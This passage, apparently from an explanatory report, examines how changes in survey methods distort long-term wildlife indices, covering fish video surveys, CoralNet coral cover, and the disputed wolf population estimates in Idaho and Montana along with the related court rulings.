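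Martin and colleagues mention calibration work for both the stereo system and the Sphere-Cam, but give no conversion factors. Their model of the red snapper index does not adjust for the camera. The western index fell by 47% between 2018 and 2019, the first year after the stereo system was retired, but the camera may have had nothing to do with the drop. The index had also risen 2.6-fold between 2006 and 2007, though the survey used the same camcorder in both years. With swings this large, nobody could detect a 20% or 30% camera effect by looking at the graph.

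Published values can also change without a new survey. Campbell and colleagues give the western index for 2017 as 3.04, and Martin and colleagues give it as 4.75. The raw average for that year also differs, from 3.06 fish per video in the first paper to 4.73 in the second, so the statistical model cannot be the main reason. Neither paper explains the difference. An agency that kept each version of its data could at least find out which videos or counts had changed.

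Adding survey sites can also cause a step in the series. The combined video index for gag in the Gulf peaked in 2006, the year a second survey was added to it, according to the Gulf Council (2026). Young gag live on shallow reefs and move offshore as they mature. *Indices of abundance for Gulf gag* reports a clear change in the sizes of gag recorded after the series expanded beyond deeper sites. A conversion factor cannot fix this, because a count of mostly large, older fish contains little information about young ones.

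### Factors that depend on density

A conversion factor can also stop working when the population changes. The fish-counting software in the Gulf, for example, finds a smaller share of vermilion snapper on crowded reefs. If NOAA had run its overlap study on reefs with 20 fish, it would have multiplied the software's counts by about 4.7. If every reef later had only ten fish, the converted count would be about 14, and a 50% decline would look like a 28% decline.

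Overlap sites therefore need to range from crowded to nearly empty. If the relationship is curved, or does not pass through zero, the agency needs a conversion that varies with the count. It should also repeat the comparison if the population grows or shrinks beyond the range of counts it tested.

### Automated coral cover in the Pacific

In the 2019 CoralNet study, researchers tested whether software could continue a series that people had started. NOAA's Pacific reef survey takes 30 photographs at each site, and analysts identify what lies under ten random points in each photograph. The researchers trained CoralNet on half of the labelled photographs and had it label the other half, then swapped the halves. They did this separately for the main Hawaiian Islands and American Samoa. For each region, the table uses the version that best matched the human estimates of coral cover.

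| Measure | Main Hawaiian Islands | American Samoa |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in coral cover, software minus people | −0.6 points | +1.0 points |
| Typical spread of that difference between sites (standard deviation) | 3.4 points | 2.7 points |
| Comparisons between islands or years with the same statistical result | 310 of 325 | 10 of 10 |

The results support using CoralNet for total coral cover, but not for every group. It overestimated turf algae by 10.9 percentage points in Hawaii and 6.2 in American Samoa. It also underestimated *Montipora*, a common type of coral, by 1.7 points in Hawaii, so an island could look different from its neighbours just because it has more of that coral.

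Small average differences can still matter where coral is scarce. On Oahu and Kauai, coral covered only about 5% to 7% of the seabed, and the software and human estimates differed by about 2 percentage points every year. If the agency had switched from people to software partway through the series, coral cover there could have seemed to change by about a third, and the regional average would not have shown the problem. Because the gap was consistent, the agency could correct for it with a separate adjustment for each island.

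The study included photographs from 2010 and 2012, although the training labels came only from later years. In Hawaii, the difference exceeded 2.5 points for only two of the 26 combinations of island and year, both from 2010. The software may have been less accurate on the older photographs, but the analysts had also used a different program and a slightly different set of categories then. The data from American Samoa covered only 2015, so they cannot show whether the software would reproduce a trend there.

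NOAA Fisheries reports that CoralNet became the Pacific reef programme's standard tool for image analysis, with more than 100,000 images. People also use CoralNet to label points by hand, so the software may not have produced all the labels. In July 2018, few CoralNet users let it label anything automatically, and half of those who did accepted only labels with a confidence of at least 90%.

### When the methods never overlapped

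An agency that has kept its recordings can still create an overlap between counts by people and by software, or by two versions of the same software. The CoralNet researchers did this with the 2010 and 2012 photographs. The comparison can be more precise than one between vessels or cameras, because both methods use the same images. Prior and colleagues suggest in *Estimating precision and accuracy of automated video post-processing* that if the software's accuracy changes over time, agencies could run an updated version on their video archives.

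Reprocessing old recordings cannot correct for a change of camera, because software cannot count fish that were outside the old camera's view. Software trained on recent footage may also perform worse on older footage. The first training images for NOAA's fish software came from the 2018 and 2019 surveys, so before relying on the software's counts from 1990s videos, the agency would need to compare them with the original human counts.

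Reprocessing also takes storage and computing time. A year of Gulf survey video is about 30 terabytes, and at the speed NOAA measured in 2026, one computer would need about 230 days to process it. Reprocessing also changes past estimates, so the agency has to keep the original results if it wants to explain earlier catch limits.

Staff can recount earlier years with a new method only if the recordings survive. In the Gulf survey's first year, 1992, staff counted a fish every time it came into view, so they could count the same fish several times. Later staff could have recounted the videos using MaxN, but Hurricane Katrina destroyed the tapes. Martin and colleagues leave 1992 out of the index.

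A second option is to estimate the step statistically. The agency fits a trend to the whole series and adds a term δ for every year after the change:

log(index) = a + b × year + δ × (1 after the change, 0 before) + random variation

The model attributes any sudden change at the changeover to the new method. If the population halved that year, the model would remove the decline from the series. If the agency had treated the Atlantic red snapper series this way, it would have removed nearly all of the increase between 2014 and 2015, including any real growth.

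A second survey whose method stayed the same can help separate the two causes. The Atlantic cameras sit on traps that the survey has used since 1990, so scientists could check whether trap catches also rose in 2015. They can also use the traps to estimate how often the cameras miss fish. Using 11,091 paired samples, *Detection of fish on video* estimates that when traps confirmed a species was present, the cameras detected bank sea bass about 49% of the time and red porgy about 91%.

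Scientists can also try to convert every camera's counts to the actual number of fish, as *Model-based calibration of gear-specific fish abundance survey data* (2025) aims to do. It describes an earlier small survey that paired a camera with an echosounder, which measures fish numbers from their echoes but can confuse species that reflect sound similarly. Converting the counts could make those from different cameras comparable, but it needs new fieldwork and cannot measure the performance of a camera that no longer exists.

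The last option is to end the old series and start another. This avoids a doubtful conversion and may be the best choice if the survey now covers a different part of the population, as with gag. But the agency can no longer measure the change between the two periods directly. A stock assessment can use both series with a separate catchability coefficient (q) for each, but it then needs other evidence, such as catches or another survey, to connect them.

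A new series also takes time to become useful. If each yearly estimate has an error of 15% and the stock declines by 5% a year, the agency would need about eight surveys to have a better than even chance of finding a statistically significant decline. By then, the stock would have fallen by about 30%.

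## Wolf counts in Idaho and Montana

In 2024, Idaho stopped using camera traps to estimate its wolf population and switched to a method based on the ages and genes of dead wolves. The next year, a federal judge faulted the US Fish and Wildlife Service for relying on wolf estimates from Idaho and Montana without answering scientific criticism of them. The dispute was about the population models that estimated wolf numbers from observations, and nobody showed that the software that helped sort Idaho's pictures had failed.

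Both states want fewer wolves. Congress ended federal protection for wolves in Idaho and Montana in 2011, and both legislatures have pushed for more hunting and trapping since 2021. East Idaho News' *Ghost wolves* reports that Idaho's plan for 2023 to 2028 aims for an average of about 500 wolves. The state estimates that people would have to kill about 37% of the population each year to reach that number. For 2023, Idaho's old method gave an estimate of 1,150 wolves and its new method gave 840. If Idaho set the kill at 37% of 1,150 when there were only 840 wolves, people would kill about half of them.

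### Ten million pictures a summer

Idaho ran its statewide camera survey every summer from 2019 to 2023. For the first three years, Thompson and colleagues report an average of 555 cameras and 10.2 million pictures a year. They used an earlier occupancy survey to divide the state's wolf country into three zones by how likely wolves were to live there. Within each zone, staff put cameras in the kind of habitat where packs raise pups in summer and, where possible, pointed them at trails or little-used roads.

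MegaDetector found a possible object in about 15% of the pictures. Staff reviewed those with a score of at least 0.8 and named the species. Wolf experts then rechecked every picture labelled as a wolf or coyote. In 2020, this process found 4,276 wolf pictures among 9.8 million.

To check whether the software caused reviewers to miss animals, the Idaho Department of Fish and Game compared reviewers who used it with reviewers who didn't. Those who used it found more than 99% of the wolves, elk, deer, bears and moose that the others found. The population estimate is proportional to the number of wolf detections, so missing 1% of them would lower an estimate of 1,500 wolves by about 15.

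Thompson and colleagues give one recall figure for all five kinds of animal and do not say how many wolves the test included. If the figure combines all five, results for the more common elk and deer could hide a lower recall for wolves. Idaho had also supplied millions of the pictures used to train MegaDetector, so results might be worse in another state.

Repeating the check with random pictures would take a lot of work. If the software had missed a quarter of the wolf pictures in 2020, reviewers would have had to look at about 6,000 rejected pictures, on average, to find one wolf. A more practical check would be for people to review every picture from cameras that wolves were known to visit.

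Any such failure would also have made the count too low, whereas critics feared that Idaho was counting too many wolves.

### How the space-to-event model works

Idaho used the space-to-event model that Minnesota later applied to deer, which estimates density from the area searched before an animal appears. The model repeats the search for each of many moments during the summer. If wolves are located independently of one another, the estimate is

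density = (number of moments with a wolf) / (total area searched)

At most moments, no camera shows a wolf. For each of these moments, the model adds the area covered by all the cameras to the total without adding a detection.

The cameras took a picture every ten minutes and whenever something moved in front of them. Thompson and colleagues treated the motion-triggered pictures as samples taken at fixed times by using only those that fell within a two-second window every 30 seconds. They chose two seconds because a wolf had typically been in view for about that long before it triggered the camera. A one-second window missed some wolves and gave a lower estimate.

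These detections are rare, judging by the published averages. A camera covered about 39 square metres, so 528 working cameras together covered about 0.02 square kilometres at once. If 1,500 wolves lived in the 33,539 square kilometres of mapped habitat, a wolf would be in view of a camera at about one moment in 1,100. July and August contain about 179,000 half-minute moments, so the cameras would detect a wolf at roughly 160 of them. Each detection would account for about nine wolves in the statewide total. These figures are approximate because the state ran the model separately in each zone.

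With so few detections, one camera can change the result. In 2019, two cameras happened to face places where wolves rested, and they took 3,143 of that year's 8,110 wolf pictures. Thompson and colleagues excluded both cameras because repeated pictures of the same resting wolves are not independent observations. They excluded another camera in 2021 for the same reason.

| Summer | Published estimate (95% interval) | Estimate with every camera |
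|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,545 (1,175–2,040) | 3,926 |
| 2020 | 1,556 (1,193–2,031) | 1,556 |
| 2021 | 1,543 (1,177–2,024) | 2,595 |

Removing the cameras is defensible, but the apparent stability of the population depends on it. The removals may also make the estimates too low, because resting wolves are part of the population. Thompson and colleagues give no numerical cutoff for removing a camera and suggest that future work develop a fixed rule.

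Estimates for zones within the state also changed much more than the total, which stayed steady. Between 2019 and 2020, the estimate for the zone where wolves were most likely to live fell from 978 to 548, while the estimate for the middle zone rose from 295 to 728. In each zone, the 95% intervals for the two years did not overlap. Wolves may have moved, or errors in the two zones may have happened to cancel out.

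### Could the estimates have hidden a decline?

Scott Creel, an ecologist at Montana State University, feared that the methods in both states would give estimates "that wouldn't change, even if the wolf numbers were really changing". *Methods to estimate population sizes of wolves in Idaho and Montana* gives several reasons. Cameras pointed at trails are not a random sample of the landscape, and wolves travel in packs, so their locations are not independent. The margins of error were also wide enough to conceal a large decline.

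The published intervals support the last point. With errors of that size, the population would have had to fall by about 30% between two summers for the estimates to differ significantly. The intervals may be wider than necessary, because they add up the three zones' lower limits and upper limits. If the zones' errors were independent, a fall of about 20% would have been enough. But Creel points out that the intervals appear to leave out uncertainty about how much habitat wolves use.

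The habitat map could make the wolf population look stable when it is falling. Researchers based the map on places where packs had raised pups between 1996 and 2006, and the state multiplied the density at its cameras by the same mapped area every year. Creel argues that wolves may become more selective about habitat as their numbers fall. If hunting first removed wolves from poorer habitat and the rest stayed in the best places, the density at the cameras could remain steady while the total fell. The estimate would be hyperstable, like the software's counts of vermilion snapper on crowded reefs.

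Some of Creel's other objections apply to an earlier Idaho study with 206 cameras, which relied entirely on pictures triggered by movement and did not measure the area each camera covered. The statewide survey used both motion-triggered and timed pictures, and it measured each camera's view.

Creel and the state drew different conclusions from the earlier study, which compared camera estimates with estimates based on DNA from wolf droppings. Thompson and colleagues cite it as evidence that pointing cameras at trails did little harm to the estimates. Creel notes that the DNA estimate fell from 184 wolves in 2017 to 125 in 2018, while the camera estimate rose from 153 to 188. The methods' two-year averages differed by only about 10%, but their trends were opposite. The trend matters more to a state trying to reduce its wolf population, although two years are too few to show how often the trends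 would differ.

Idaho officials rejected Creel's criticism. In July 2024, Shane Roberts, the department's wildlife bureau chief, said the new method had produced similar estimates from different data for 2019 to 2022. He said this refuted the idea that the camera estimates were "wildly erroneous".

The camera estimates eventually fell from 1,543 in 2021 to 840 in 2023, a 46% decline, so the method could show a large drop. It could still have missed a smaller one. The new method shows a 6% decline between May 2020 and May 2021, while the camera estimates for those two summers differed by less than 1%.

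### The switch to age and genetics

Idaho changed methods mainly because its own research suggested that the cameras would become less reliable as wolves became scarcer. With about 160 independent detections, the standard error is about 8% of the estimate. If the population fell to the state's goal of 500, the same cameras would record about 55 detections, and the standard error would rise to about 14%. A single camera facing a resting place would also affect the total more.

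Idaho Fish and Game's *Wolf Population Estimation* (2025) explains that the new method combines two established techniques. The method uses a tooth from every dead wolf the department checks. The tooth gives the wolf's age and DNA, and the DNA shows which wolves were close relatives.

The first is close-kin mark-recapture, which works because a sample from a small population contains more close relatives than a sample of the same size from a large one. Suppose hunters kill 100 pups, which can be paired in 4,950 ways, and DNA shows that 50 of the pairs are littermates. If all litters are the same size and every pup is equally likely to die, the chance that two pups are littermates is about one divided by the number of litters. The state would then have about 99 litters.

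The second technique, approximate Bayesian computation, simulates many possible wolf populations with different sizes, birth rates and death rates. It keeps the simulations whose results most resemble the real data, and the population sizes in those simulations give the estimate and its uncertainty.

This approach avoids having to interpret camera views, but it depends on which wolves people kill. If trappers often caught several pups from the same litter, for example, littermates would be too common in the sample, and the simple calculation above would give too few litters. The full model may allow for this. According to East Idaho News, when reporters asked for the methods in 2025, the department referred them to a video of a commission meeting. The department later submitted a paper to a journal.

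Idaho had collected data from dead wolves for years, so it could calculate the new estimates back to 2017 and compare the two methods as in an overlap study. Roberts described the result as five years of "virtually identical" estimates, and the department's 2025 paper calls them "statistically equal". But for 2023, the camera estimate was 840 wolves and the new method's was 1,150. Estimates this far apart can still be statistically equal if their margins of error are wide.

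To cause the entire gap in 2023, MegaDetector would have had to miss about 27% of the wolves it should have found, a far worse result than in the earlier check. That check covered earlier pictures, so it cannot rule out a later loss of accuracy, but there is no published evidence of one. Sampling error, the camera model's assumptions or an error in the new method could also explain the gap.

### Two estimates of 1,235

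According to States Newsroom's *Idaho Department of Fish and Game revises and increases 2023 wolf population estimate* (2025), the department added four measurements to the new model after finding in simulations that they made it more accurate. This raised the official estimate for August 2023 from 1,150 wolves to 1,235.

At about the same time, the department began reporting the population for May instead of August. Wolf numbers peak in May, just after the pups are born, and fall during the rest of the year. Officials believe the new method is most accurate for May because it estimates the number of litters. The August date had fit the earlier camera surveys, which ran in July and August.

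The first May estimate, for 2024, also happened to be 1,235. The Gilmer Mirror's *Idaho’s wolf population drops as state encourages more hunting, trapping* (2026) gives the latest figure, 1,129 for May 2025, and lists earlier May estimates, including 1,333 for 2023.

| Date of estimate | Method | Wolves |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Age and genetics | 1,333 |
| August 2023 | Cameras | 840 |
| August 2023 | Age and genetics, first version | 1,150 |
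| August 2023 | Age and genetics, revised | 1,235 |
| May 2024 | Age and genetics | 1,235 |
| August 2024 | Age and genetics | 1,140 |
| May 2025 | Age and genetics | 1,129 |

Comparing the same month in each year shows that the estimated population fell by 7% from May to May, or 8% from August to August. Comparing August 2023 with May 2024 instead shows no change if the revised August estimate is used, or 7% growth if the original is used. The next May estimate was 9% lower than the May 2024 one.

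The month of the estimate also affects how close Idaho appears to be to its goal. Jeff Abrams of the Idaho Conservation League told States Newsroom that a May estimate does not show how low the population falls in winter. Under Idaho's plan, the population should average about 500 wolves, with a low of about 350, so a single estimate from the annual peak cannot show whether the state has met either target.

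### The 2025 ruling

Conservation groups petitioned the Fish and Wildlife Service in 2021 to protect wolves in the northern Rockies or across the western United States. The Service decided in February 2024 that listing was not warranted. Its supporting report put the western population at 2,797, including roughly 1,000 wolves each in Idaho and Montana, so the two disputed estimates made up about 70% of the total.

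On August 5, 2025, Judge Donald Molloy of the federal district court in Montana overturned that finding and sent the petitions back to the Service. According to the ruling, as quoted by the news site WyoFile, the Service had violated its duty to use the best available science by relying on both states' estimates without addressing the criticisms. Molloy held that the Service had to "meaningfully account for uncertainty and address substantive criticism".

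The passages on the estimates concern the population models, and the ones WyoFile quotes do not mention image software. They also do not establish how many wolves either state had. An agency can therefore lose a case over a count that nobody has proved wrong, if it fails to respond to serious objections. Requiring agencies to respond gives less protection against an undetected change in a classifier, because critics cannot raise a problem that nobody has noticed.

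Molloy also overturned the finding because of problems that better population estimates alone would not have fixed. He found that the Service had not properly considered the effects of the heaviest hunting and trapping, even though it acknowledged that high kill rates could leave fewer than 100 wolves in each state. It had also given too little attention to political pressure on the state agencies. Humane World Action Fund's *Conservation groups say decision brings hope for recovery amid aggressive state policies* (2025) reports his further ruling that the Service had to consider the wolf's historical range in the southern Rockies and could not disregard the possible importance of its recent return to Colorado.

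The ruling did not restore federal protection, and nothing changed immediately for wolves (Sherwood 2025, *Court ruling could lead to more gray wolf protections in eastern Oregon*). The federal government, three states and hunting groups appealed (Mott 2026, *The future of wolf protections in the West hangs on the Ninth Circuit*). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, heard arguments on October 13, 2026, and had not ruled by early December.

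Federal policy may change before the court case ends. The Center for Biological Diversity's *9th Circuit to Hear Wolf Protections Arguments* (2026) reports that the Trump administration told the Service in September 2026 to consider removing the remaining protections for wolves nationwide.

### Montana's revised model

Montana's estimates changed even more than Idaho's, although the state did not use an image classifier. Its integrated patch occupancy model, or iPOM, starts with wolf sightings by hunters and agency biologists. It uses them to estimate the area where wolves live, then calculates

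wolves = (occupied area / average territory size) × average pack size × 1.125

The final factor adds wolves that live outside packs.

Because the model multiplies and divides these estimates, an error in any one of them carries through to the total. Creel compared the model's territory sizes with those of 26 packs that researchers had tracked by GPS. The real territories averaged about 580 square kilometres, about 200 more than the model's average. An underestimate that large would make the same area appear to hold about 50% more packs.

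Creel's worry about false stability also fits Montana better than Idaho. Montana's model predicted territory and pack sizes largely from information that changed little or not at all, such as how rugged the land was. Its estimates of pack size stayed constant from 2012 to 2017, although the average size of observed packs varied by about 25%. Creel also criticized the 1.125 multiplier, because hunters' sightings already include some lone wolves.

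In July 2026, Montana released a new version of its wolf population model, which estimated about 725 wolves, 34% below the previous estimate of 1,094. Mott (2026), in *New wolf estimate could reshape Montana’s hunting season*, explains that the old version used only the best-quality pack counts. In recent years, counts that staff rated moderate quality had begun to show noticeably smaller packs. Including those counts lowered the new version's estimate of pack size. The state also changed the model's code, and the new version shows a declining population.

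Most of the difference between 1,094 and 725 therefore cannot be a one-year fall in wolf numbers. Including the moderate-quality counts may have corrected an overestimate, or it may have introduced an underestimate if observers tend to miss some members of a pack when their view is poor. The state would need complete counts of the same packs to tell which happened.

After the revision, state biologists proposed cutting the hunting and trapping quota from 452 wolves to 250. The Fish and Wildlife Commission adopted a limit of 300 on August 19, according to *MT scales back wolf harvest numbers* (Mott, 2026), which gives the previous quota as 458 rather than 452. One commissioner said the higher limit could satisfy the state's duty to reduce the population without bringing back federal protection. People on both sides of the debate told the commission they distrusted the new estimate.

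The quota of 300 is about 41% of the new population estimate. The old quota was also about 41% of the old estimate, so the commission cut the quota by almost the same proportion as the change in the model reduced the estimate. The biologists' proposal would have lowered the share to 34%.

The new limit may not reduce the number of wolves killed, because hunters and trappers took only 247 the previous season. That is 23% of the earlier estimate of 1,094 wolves, but 34% of the revised estimate of 725. In the studies Creel cites, wolf populations decline once people kill more than 19% to 29% of them a year.
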